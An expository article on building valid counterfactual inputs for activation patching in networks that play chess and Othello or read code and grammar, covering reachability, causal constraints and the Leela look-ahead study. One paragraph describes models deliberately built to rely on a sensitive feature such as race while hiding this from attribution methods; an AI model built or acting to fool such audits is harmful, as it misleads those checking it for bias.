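# Building valid counterfactual inputs for causal interpretability in chess, Othello, code and grammar

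## Causal interventions and the second input they need

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. These numbers are called activations, and together they make up the network's hidden state. To find out which activations produce a given output, researchers run the network on the input they want to explain (the clean input) and again on an altered version (the counterfactual input, which many papers call the corrupted input). They then copy activations from one run into the other. What they find depends heavily on how they altered the input. Altering an input well is difficult in domains with strict rules, such as chess, the board game Othello, computer code and grammar, because a careless edit can easily produce a position that no game reaches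 or a program that does not run.

### Reading information out is not enough

Probing is an older method that takes less work and needs no second input. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares of a chessboard. Each probe classified its square into one of 13 states, either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of piece in either colour.

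An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello, and also probed a copy with random weights for comparison. The untrained copy's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time, so it can hardly have been using the board to choose moves. Yet a linear probe on its first layer got only about 27% of squares wrong, compared with 47% for always answering "empty", because even random weights preserve some information about the input moves.

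Trained networks also carry information that they seem not to use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden state, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 90%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not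 detectably correlate with how much erasure reduced word prediction accuracy.

The phrase result needs some care. When the researchers hid the target word from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase beginnings did lower performance by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions. A null result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a network may hold the same information in a second place or reach the same answer by another route, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Still, the experiment is the right kind of test, because it changes something inside the network and measures the effect on the output.

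### Activation patching, step by step

Such tests are based on the counterfactual theory of causation, in which an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this theory to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. Activation patching applies it to one part of a network at a time. It can be used, for example, on a chess network given a position with a single winning move.

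1. **Clean run.** The network processes the position and gives the winning move a probability of 50%. The experimenter converts this to log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which here is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.
2. **Counterfactual run.** The network processes the same position with one pawn moved, so that the move no longer wins. Suppose its probability is now 2%, or log odds of −3.89. The experimenter saves the activations.
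3. **Patched run.** The network processes the clean position again, but at one chosen place, say one square in one layer, the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. Suppose the log odds come out at −1.88.

The effect of the patch is the difference between the first run and the third, a fall of 1.88 in log odds. This is a little under half of the distance between the clean run and the counterfactual one. Replacing one activation therefore lowered the winning move's probability from 50% to 1/(1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The 50% and the 2% are invented, but the 1.88 is an average that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) measured for one kind of square in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, while testing whether a chess network considers future moves.

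Log odds are useful because the same change in them can be a large or small change in probability, depending on where it starts. A fall of 1.88 takes 50% to 13%, but it takes 99.9% only to 99.3%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a related measure, the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. Components of a transformer (the architecture of nearly all the networks discussed here) mostly add to such scores, so differences in score roughly reflect each component's contribution. Counting only whether the top answer is right can miss a component that contributes a lot without changing the top answer. The logit difference can also mislead, because a network running on the counterfactual input is usually confident in the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages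 the network will lower that confidence and look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two scores separately.

An intervention can avoid a second input by setting an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. But an activation carries many pieces of information at once. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda list the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing an activation disturbs whichever of these it carries. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest fixed, while patching from the Italian version of the prompt changes the language instead. Patching also gives each component it changes a value that the component takes on some actual input, which *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods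 (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mentions as a common argument for the technique. However, the combination of patched and unpatched values may still be one the network never produces on its own.

### Two directions

The three steps above copy a counterfactual activation into the clean run. This is called noising, and it shows whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. An experimenter can also copy a clean activation into the counterfactual run, which is called denoising and shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

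The two directions of patching do not give the same answer with the sign reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are both on for the clean input and both off for the counterfactual input. In one version of the circuit C needs both A and B (an AND gate), and in the other it needs only one of them (an OR gate).

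| Component patched | AND gate, noising | AND gate, denoising | OR gate, noising | OR gate, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | breaks behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores behaviour |
| B alone | breaks behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores behaviour |
| C alone | breaks behaviour | restores behaviour | breaks behaviour | restores behaviour |

Denoising alone will miss A and B in the AND gate, and noising alone will miss them in the OR gate. Real networks contain both kinds of gate. The OR case appears as backup behaviour, where researchers knock out certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) and other heads take over some of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the loss, so the original head is still visible but looks much less important than it is. *A Theory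 of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the two methods can give completely different results. Patching in any one of several redundant components is enough to flip a decision, while deleting any one of them changes nothing.

A component can also be "sufficient" in this sense without doing most of the computation behind the behaviour. A late component's clean activation already reflects the results of earlier components, so patching it into the counterfactual run may fully restore the behaviour even though those earlier components are all still in their counterfactual state.

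### A component that does not change has no effect

Everything so far takes the counterfactual input as given. Its influence on the result follows from the definition of the patching effect, which in the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, reads:

effect of S = M(clean run) − M(clean run with S set to its counterfactual value)

Here S is the component under test and M is the score, such as the log odds of the right move. If S has the same activation on both inputs, the patch replaces that activation with an identical one, so later layers receive the same values and the output doesn't change. The effect is exactly M(clean run) − M(clean run) = 0, however much the network depends on S. In denoising, the patch likewise leaves the counterfactual run unchanged and recovers nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that backfire in language models, includes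 a related check on its code, in which a run with nothing patched must reproduce the unpatched probability exactly.

Patching every component one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate each component's effect by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two inputs by the gradient (how steeply the score changes as the activation changes). The estimate is zero if the activations are the same and low if they differ only slightly, even when the gradient is steep.

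A patching effect of zero can mean that the network does not use the component, that a backup component compensated for it, or that the two inputs did not differ in anything the component responds to. For example, if two chess positions differ by one pawn and have the same castling rights, patching a component that carries only castling rights will have zero effect, even in a position where castling is the best move. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that register that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country.

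In networks that process input from left to right, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens (the units of input, such as words or moves) up to that point. If two lists of moves first differ at move 20, every activation at moves 1 to 19 is identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect.

One remedy is to change more of the input, but Jenner and colleagues note that when two positions are very different, many components differ between the runs, and patching no longer isolates the mechanism of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes while exploring and a wide range of changes when confirming a finished hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In their example, John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment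 tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name at all.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time is usually a step towards finding a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. They test the claim by leaving the circuit alone and replacing the activations of everything else, typically with counterfactual ones. The score is called faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as

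faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the network with every component replaced. Say the full network favours the right answer by 4, the fully replaced network favours the wrong one by 2, and the circuit favours the right answer by 3. Faithfulness is then (3 + 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.83. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means it does no better than no circuit at all. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, an open competition between circuit-finding methods, kept this formula and Mueller and colleagues' practice of fixing one counterfactual for each input, so that everyone's scores refer to the same comparison.

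A high score is less conclusive than it looks. The counterfactual enters both the numerator and the denominator, and the zero-effect result applies here too. A component with the same activation on both inputs keeps its clean value even when it is left out of the circuit, so omitting it does not lower the score. There may also be more than one faithful circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. Within each model, the circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable in what they computed.

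### What the network reads

How hard it is to produce a counterfactual depends on what the network takes as input, which varies across the networks in this field.

Leela Chess Zero, the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, takes a single board state as input and processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a word. An experimenter can therefore change one square and keep the rest of the input the same in both runs.

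Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess model read lists of moves and never receive the board. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The moves determine the board exactly, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) builds a benchmark of ten million games on this fact, but any record of the board has to form in the network's hidden state. No token holds the colour of the disc on E6, so an experimenter cannot change it from white to black by editing the input directly. Replacing an earlier move might change that disc, but every Othello move flips at least one other disc, so the replacement will usually change more of the board than E6. Different lists of moves can also lead to the same board, so a change to the input may leave the board unchanged.

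Language models also read text or code as a sequence of tokens. Some properties depend on a single word and are simple to edit. Mueller's example changes "The manager" to "The managers", which changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". Other properties are more like the disc on E6. The value of a variable halfway through a program, for example, depends on all the lines that have run so far and may not appear in any single token.

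Researchers can obtain a counterfactual by editing the input, generating a new input with a simulator (a program that applies the rules of the domain), or leaving the input unchanged and editing the hidden state.

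## What makes a counterfactual valid

There are four tests of validity, and an edited input can pass one and fail another. An input is well-formed if it follows the static rules of its domain, which a reader can check from the input alone. For example, each side has one king, the program parses, or the verb agrees with its subject. An input is reachable if some sequence of legal steps leads to it from the starting state. It is typical if it is likely under the distribution of the network's training data, and off-distribution if not. It is matched to the clean input if the two differ only in the variable under study.

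A chess opening shows how these can differ. White moves the pawn in front of the queen from d2 to d4, Black moves a pawn to d5, and White moves a bishop from c1 to f4. An experimenter who wants to know how a network uses the pawn on d4 might move it to another square.

If the pawn goes to c1, which the bishop has just left, the board is not well-formed, because a pawn can never stand on its own back rank. If it goes back to d2, where it started, the board looks fine, but no game can reach it. The bishop can only have left c1 through b2 or d2, and pawns that have never moved stand on both squares. Nor can the bishop be a promoted pawn, since all eight white pawns are still on the board. With the pawn on d3, the bishop could have left through d2, and the position is reachable and fairly ordinary.

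Reachable positions can also be very odd. If the pawn stays on d4 and White's king is placed on d2, a legal game can still reach the position, because White can make one extra move while Black takes two moves to reach d5. Few players would choose to play that way.

The table gives one edit from each domain. Each has a different pattern of passes and failures.

| Clean input | Edited input | Variable under study | Well-formed | Reachable | Typical | Matched |
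|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: the opening above | d4 pawn back on d2 | place of the pawn | yes | no | no | yes |
| Othello: Black opens at D3 | Black opens at F5 | colour of the disc on D4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Code: `age = 40`, then `print(age + 1)` | `age = 4000`, then the same | value of `age` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Grammar: "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" | "The key to the cabinets are rusty" | number of the subject | no | no | yes | yes |

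The grammar example breaks the agreement rule but is still typical of web text, because people often match a verb to the nearest noun. A network trained only on legal games has no typical inputs that break the rules, since every unreachable position is also off-distribution for it. In grammar, "well-formed" and "reachable" are the same test. A formal grammar counts a sentence as grammatical exactly when its rules can derive it, step by step, from a starting symbol.

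### A single flipped disc in Othello

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of the board, white on D4 and E5 and black on E4 and D5. Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc turns over. Each of Black's four possible opening moves traps exactly one white disc, so Black goes from two discs to four (one new, one turned over) and White from two to one.

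| Opening | Black discs | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | D3, D4, D5, E4 | E5 |
| C4 | C4, D4, D5, E4 | E5 |
| F5 | F5, E5, D5, E4 | D4 |
| E6 | E6, E5, D5, E4 | D4 |

These are the only reachable boards with five discs. Flipping a black disc on any of them changes the count to 3–2, and flipping the white disc changes it to 5–0. No game has either count after one move, so every single-disc flip at this point gives an unreachable board.

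Suppose the clean Othello game opens at D3, which turns D4 black, and the variable under study is the colour of D4. D4 is white only if the game opens at F5 or E6 instead, and either of those boards differs from the clean one on four squares: D4, E5, D3 and the new opening square. The experimenter must therefore choose between a counterfactual board that legal play can reach and one that matches the clean board on every square except D4. For D5 and E4, no reachable counterfactual exists after one move, because both squares are black after all four legal openings. An edit to a network's hidden state can still represent a flipped disc, and researchers have tried such edits for both reachable and unreachable boards.

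### How hard each test is to check

Static checks run almost instantly. The python-chess library, for example, detects missing or extra kings, too many pawns or pieces on one side, pawns on the first or last rank, and castling rights that do not fit the board. These checks catch mistakes such as moving White's king to d2 without removing White's castling rights. However, the bishop on f4 with its pawns on their starting squares passes all of them.

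Reachability is much harder to check. It requires retrograde analysis, which works backwards from a position to the moves that could have led to it. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a position can arise from a starting position is PSPACE-complete on n × n boards. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a method for solving them that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

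The first half of the proof is that polynomial memory is enough, since a program can guess a game move by move and store only the current position. For the second half, Brunner and colleagues translate Subway Shuffle, a puzzle already known to be PSPACE-complete, into a chess position. Lines of bishops serve as the tracks, and walls of jammed pieces keep them in place. The chess position has a legal history exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

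Brunner and colleagues call a move played in reverse an "unmove". Unmoves follow looser rules than moves do. Pawns go backwards, and a piece can step back and leave a captured piece on the square where it stood. Histories can also be extremely long. Brunner and colleagues cite an example by Shitov of two legal positions that are exponentially many moves apart, so a proof that a position is reachable may be too long to write down.

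The theorem is about boards of growing size and, as Pricope notes in *RetroChessBench* (2026), does not classify the difficulty of problems on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Those problems are still hard in practice. The benchmark has 12 composed problems, which ask for either the last moves before a given position or a full game of an exact length that ends in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, gave the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the problems partly because the model had failed on them, so these figures are for hard cases, not the average position.

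In a typical mistake, the model's output ruled out any game of the required 45 single moves because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's route. In the reference game, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. A diagram shows where the pieces stand, but not the order of events, the captured pieces or any promotions. Ordinary chess engines search forwards for strong moves, so they are little help in reconstructing a game, though specialised programs can reconstruct some.

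One of the 12 problems is an edited position. Pricope moved a white rook from h8 to g8, leaving every other piece where it was, to make the published diagram harder to recall. The problem lets solvers assume that the position is reachable. It may well be, but Pricope has not supplied a complete game that reaches it, so there is no full proof.

A single game that leads to a position proves it reachable, but proving a position unreachable requires an argument that covers every possible game, like the trapped bishop or the count of Othello discs. Still, in *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp reports that he and Peter Österlund classified a million positions, drawn at random from a set that includes every legal one, and found 56,011 of them legal, or about one in 18. Random positions are far stranger than a position from a real game with one pawn moved, so this rate cannot be used to estimate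 how often a small edit will produce an illegal position.

For code, checking that a program parses is as quick as the static chess checks. Reachability is about which states the program can get to when it runs. If `age = 40` becomes `agee = 40` and the next line is still `print(age + 1)`, the program parses but stops with an error on the second line, so no run gets past that line. No algorithm can decide for every program whether a run will reach a given state, because it would also solve the halting problem (whether a program ever stops). For a short program that takes no input and does stop, running it gives the answer.

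An input can be more or less typical, depending on the training data. A random legal game of Othello is typical for a network trained on random games but off-distribution for one trained on tournament games. A researcher can test matching only after naming the variable under study, and the rules often tie that variable to others.

### Variables that cannot change on their own

Researchers usually reason formally about interventions with a causal model, in which equations set the values of variables from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant, and an experimenter can do this to any set of variables at once.

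*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) points out that this allows too much. Take two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and their total, TOT. Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and TOT to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. The relation LDL + HDL = TOT is arithmetic, not causal, so an ordinary causal model has no good way to represent it.

They therefore add a list of permitted states to the model. The result of an intervention must satisfy the remaining equations and be on the list. If no state does both, the intervention has no solution, and every statement about what would follow from it is vacuously true. For example, "If LDL were 120, HDL 70 and TOT 180, the patient would be healthy" is true, and so is the same sentence with "ill" in place of "healthy".

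Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that allows interventions on tied variables. It disconnects a variable by deleting its equation and letting the constraint determine its value. Suppose diet has fixed LDL at 120 and HDL at 70, and someone asks what would happen if TOT were 180.

- With both equations in place there is no solution.
- With LDL disconnected, HDL stays at 70 and LDL falls to 110.
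- With HDL disconnected, LDL stays at 120 and HDL falls to 60.
- With both disconnected, any pair that adds up to 180 will do. This is what they call an ambiguous intervention, a term they take from Spirtes and Scheines.

The choice matters because LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries and HDL helps clear it. A drop in total cholesterol is good for the patient if it comes from lower LDL, but bad if it comes from lower HDL.

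The same problem arises in the Othello opening. No reachable board has D4 white and every other square unchanged. If other squares can change, two boards are possible, the one after F5 and the one after E6, so "make D4 white" is ambiguous too. A change in the network's output might then come from D4, from E5 or from the position of the new disc.

What counts as matched also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Another of their examples is a point on a plane, which can be described by its coordinates x and y or by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point starts at x = 3, y = 4, which is a distance of 5, and moves to x = 4. Sliding it sideways keeps y at 4 and raises the distance to about 5.7. Rotating it about the origin keeps the distance at 5 and lowers y to 3. Moving it straight outwards keeps the angle and raises y to about 5.3. It is impossible to change x without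 also changing y, the distance or the angle.

Causal constraints models, a related framework, list the interventions under which each constraint holds. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) developed them for systems that settle into equilibrium, and proved that an ordinary causal model cannot fully describe even a basic enzyme reaction. In that reaction, the free enzyme and the enzyme bound in a complex always add up to the starting amount, unless someone intervenes on either of them. The ideal gas law, by contrast, holds under every intervention.

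The same distinction applies to networks. In a network that reads lists of Othello moves, the 4–1 count holds after any edit to the list that leaves a legal first move. Editing the hidden state can break the count, as could editing the input of a network that read the board directly. So a constraint can hold throughout the data but fail under the experimenter's intervention.

### Small miracles and different histories

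In a world that runs on fixed laws, events could have gone differently only if a law had been broken or the background conditions had been different (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022, *Backtracking Counterfactuals*). Most philosophers have followed David Lewis in taking the first option, a "small miracle" that changes the event and leaves everything before it alone. Interventions in a causal model work the same way. The second option, backtracking, keeps every law and changes the history.

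Their example is the standard firing squad case. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if A had not shot. On the miracle reading, A's rifle jams, but B still shoots and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, A always shoots at the signal and the captain always signals when ordered, so if A did not shoot, there was no order. B therefore does not shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

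Giving a network a different legal game is a backtracking counterfactual, in which the rules still hold but other things change along with the variable under study. Flipping one disc changes only that variable but leaves an illegal board, so it is a small miracle, meaning a local violation of the laws. Those laws can be the rules of the game or the computations of the network. An illegal input board violates only the rules of the game, since the network processes it as usual. Patching overrides the network's own computations, so it is a miracle in the network even when the inputs are legal.

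One difficulty with backtracking is that it often has no single answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example where X comes from outside the model, Y is X plus a disturbance, and Z is X + Y plus another disturbance. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the disturbances are 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If the extra 1 came from Y's disturbance, Z is 3, the same as under an intervention. If it came from X, then X is 2 and Z is 4. If half came from each, Z is 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues settle this with a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, usually one that favours backgrounds close to the actual one.

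Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, instead look for the alternative that requires the least total movement away from the backgrounds compatible with what was observed, a preference they describe as a modelling choice. This choice arises in chess because very many games can lead to a board with the pawn on d3, and a network that reads earlier positions as well as the current one needs one of those histories in its input.

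Some questions also have no backtracking answer. If Y always copies X, no background makes them differ, so the laws don't allow the case described by "what if X were 1 and Y were 0?" Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined scheme that permits a miracle where it is needed. They see backtracking as suited to diagnosing how something could have come about, and interventions as suited to finding out what causes what.

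### Four networks that agree on every legal input

Interpretability researchers often want to ask a question that backtracking cannot answer. To see why, suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, and the rules of the domain force a = b. Here are four networks and their outputs on two legal inputs and two illegal ones.

| Network | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
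| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a + 10(a − b) | 1 | 0 | 11 | −10 |

On legal inputs, a − b is zero and all four networks output the value that a and b share. Comparing their outputs on any number of legal inputs therefore cannot show whether a network uses a or b. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that if two causal models give the same values for every background, they also give the same answers to every backtracking question. When X and Y are always equal, for example, backtracking questions cannot distinguish between the models "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "something else causes both".

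The four networks all give different outputs on the illegal input a = 1, b = 0. One outputs 11 because it contains the term 10(a − b), which is 10 here but zero on every legal input.

Ordinary training does little to remove such a term. Write the network as a + c(a − b). Because a equals b on every training example, changing c doesn't change the output there, so the training error leaves c at its starting value. A penalty on large weights, which many training runs include, would work against the term. The sum of the squared weights is 1 for the networks that read only a or only b, 0.5 for the average, and 11² + 10² = 221 for the network with the dormant term, so in this simple case the penalty favours the average. This is not guaranteed for large networks with many layers and tied variables.

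Patching between two legal inputs can cause the same problem. Suppose each network has two hidden units, one holding a and the other b, and the output combines them. The clean input is a = b = 1 and the counterfactual input is a = b = 0, both legal. Copying only the b unit from the counterfactual run into the clean run gives the hidden state a = 1, b = 0. Each unit's value occurs on some legal input, but no legal input produces the two together. The networks' outputs are then those in the table's column for a = 1, b = 0.

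The patching effect (clean output minus patched output) of the b unit is therefore 0 in the network that reads only a, 1 in the network that reads only b, and 0.5 in the average. These values are sensible, and legal inputs alone could not have given them. In the network with the dormant term, the effect is 1 − 11 = −10, ten times the difference between the clean and counterfactual runs and in the opposite direction. Patching the a unit instead gives 1 − (−10) = 11. In a sense this network does contain two powerful, opposing mechanisms, but they cancel exactly on every legal input, which these two effects alone don't show. Patching both units together keeps the state legal and has an effect of 1 in all four networks, so it cannot distinguish them.

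If d independent quantities generate n inputs, the inputs satisfy n − d constraints. Here n is 2 and d is 1, so there is one constraint. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) notes that inputs spliced together from different examples generally break such constraints.

That paper belongs to a debate about feature attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its input features. Researchers there ran into the same problem. To measure one feature's contribution, they have to fill in the others, either with values drawn independently or with values that fit the known ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Drawing values independently correctly gave body mass index no credit, though one can object that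 this method tests the model on combinations of values no real person could have. Using values that fit the known ones gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a test on loan applications, changes based on the independent method's rankings lowered the model's predicted risk of default much further than changes based on the fitting method's rankings. In a test on cancer data with a simulated drug response, the fitting method found more of the genes that actually determined the response. Explaining how a particular network computes its output is more like the loan case.

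A model can also be deliberately built with behaviour that stays dormant on realistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. The attribution method evaluated the models on unrealistic inputs, so it gave the sensitive feature no credit.

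As a compromise, Taufiq and colleagues propose setting features independently but discarding any combination that a classifier labels as outside the data. This works when features are correlated but can still vary separately, but not when a rule ties them together completely. In the toy case, setting a to 1 leaves only b = 1 after filtering, so all four networks get the same explanation, and b gets as much credit as a even in the network that doesn't use b.

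## Edited chess positions

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and asked whether the network itself looks ahead in the single pass that turns a position into a probability for every legal move. The network plays well without search. A bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600.

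"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses patching to test whether the chess network Leela looks ahead. The test needs thousands of pairs of positions in which a small change to the board spoils a good move, ideally for a reason that only appears a few moves later. The paper uses a program to generate the edits and a second, much weaker network to choose among them. Editing the board works because Leela takes the board itself as input. For chess models that take lists of moves as input, researchers edit the hidden state instead.

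### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess extracted from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move, and Lichess supplies the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the first player's second turn.

The weak network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, against Leela's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

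- The weak network gives at most 10% probability to each move the player has to find.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles solvable by simple patterns, and the second removes those Leela gets wrong, since they offer no correct answer to explain. The third condition keeps only puzzles with a nearly forced line, because nobody could predict the third move if the opponent had several good replies. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40.

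### From a few hundred edits to one

For each puzzle, the program generates boards that differ from the original by one change. It can add a pawn of either colour to an empty square, remove a pawn, or move a piece other than a pawn to any empty square, whether or not the move is legal. A typical position has a few hundred such edits. Jenner and colleagues left out other changes, such as moving a pawn, to keep the number manageable.

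The program discards illegal boards and applies three filters to the rest.

| Network | An edit survives if | Typical edit it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | the probability of the original best move falls below 10% | a change that leaves the move good |
| Weak network | the log odds of that move fall by no more than 0.2 | an enemy pawn that attacks the square the move goes to |
| Leela | the chance of winning minus the chance of losing rises by no more than 0.1 | an enemy queen on a square where the player can take it |

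Leela initially gives the move a probability of 50% or more, so falling below 10% means its log odds drop by at least 2.2. The weak network's log odds can drop by only 0.2, which would take a move from 5% to about 4.1%. The surviving edits therefore have a large effect on Leela's choice and almost none on the weak network's. Whatever makes Leela respond to such an edit probably also explains why it solves puzzles that the weak network fails.

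If several edits survive, the program picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least. It measures the change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P stands for the probabilities on the original board, Q for those on the edited board and M for the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the legal moves. The result is 0 if the probabilities are the same. Suppose the weak network gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10% on the original board. An edit that changes these to 50%, 40% and 10% scores 0.006, and one that changes them to 20%, 30% and 50% scores 0.125, so the program would take the first.

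Jenner and colleagues call the cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. They designed the filters by hand, aiming for edits that looked interesting, and did not adjust them based on the patching results, which would have been circular.

### What the legality check leaves out

The program does not test whether any game could reach the edited board. Jenner and colleagues give one example of an illegal board, in which the opponent is in check on the player's turn. This would mean that the opponent had just left their own king under attack. Jenner and colleagues relied on python-chess for the rules of chess, and its static checks accept some impossible boards.

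Suppose White has all eight pawns and both bishops, and the edit moves the light-squared bishop to a dark square, leaving White with two dark-squared bishops. The number of pieces is normal, but no game can reach this board, because a bishop never changes square colour and no white pawn can have promoted. With one white pawn missing, the second dark-squared bishop could be a promoted pawn. That board may well be reachable, but it is not typical, since players nearly always promote to a queen.

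An impossible board may give some activations values they never take in real games. Choosing the edit that disturbs the weak network least may reduce this risk somewhat, because a very strange board would probably disturb that network more than a slightly strange one. Jenner and colleagues do not report how many of their edited boards are unreachable or whether the results differ for those boards.

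### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the paper's running example, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The edited board differs from the original at h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a change there can affect whether the rook's move is mate.

Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the edited run into the clean run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of knight to g6 fell. The largest effect came from h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers. The h6 effect is expected because the two inputs differ only on that square. The g6 effect is also expected because Leela computes a move's score only from the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

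The effect at h4 is interesting because h4 itself is the same on both boards, so any difference in its activations must come from computation that involves h6. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the edited square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

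They then patched the output of each attention head in turn. Patching L12H12, the 12th head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. Each attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information each square receives from each other square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example).

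Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so this result is very specific. In most puzzles, though, the drop was below 1.5, so Leela must usually have other routes for the same information or not depend on it much.

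### Longer lines and positions with two good moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the method to lines of up to seven moves. Cruz sorts puzzles by where the moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares are different, and in a 122 puzzle, the third move lands where the reply did.

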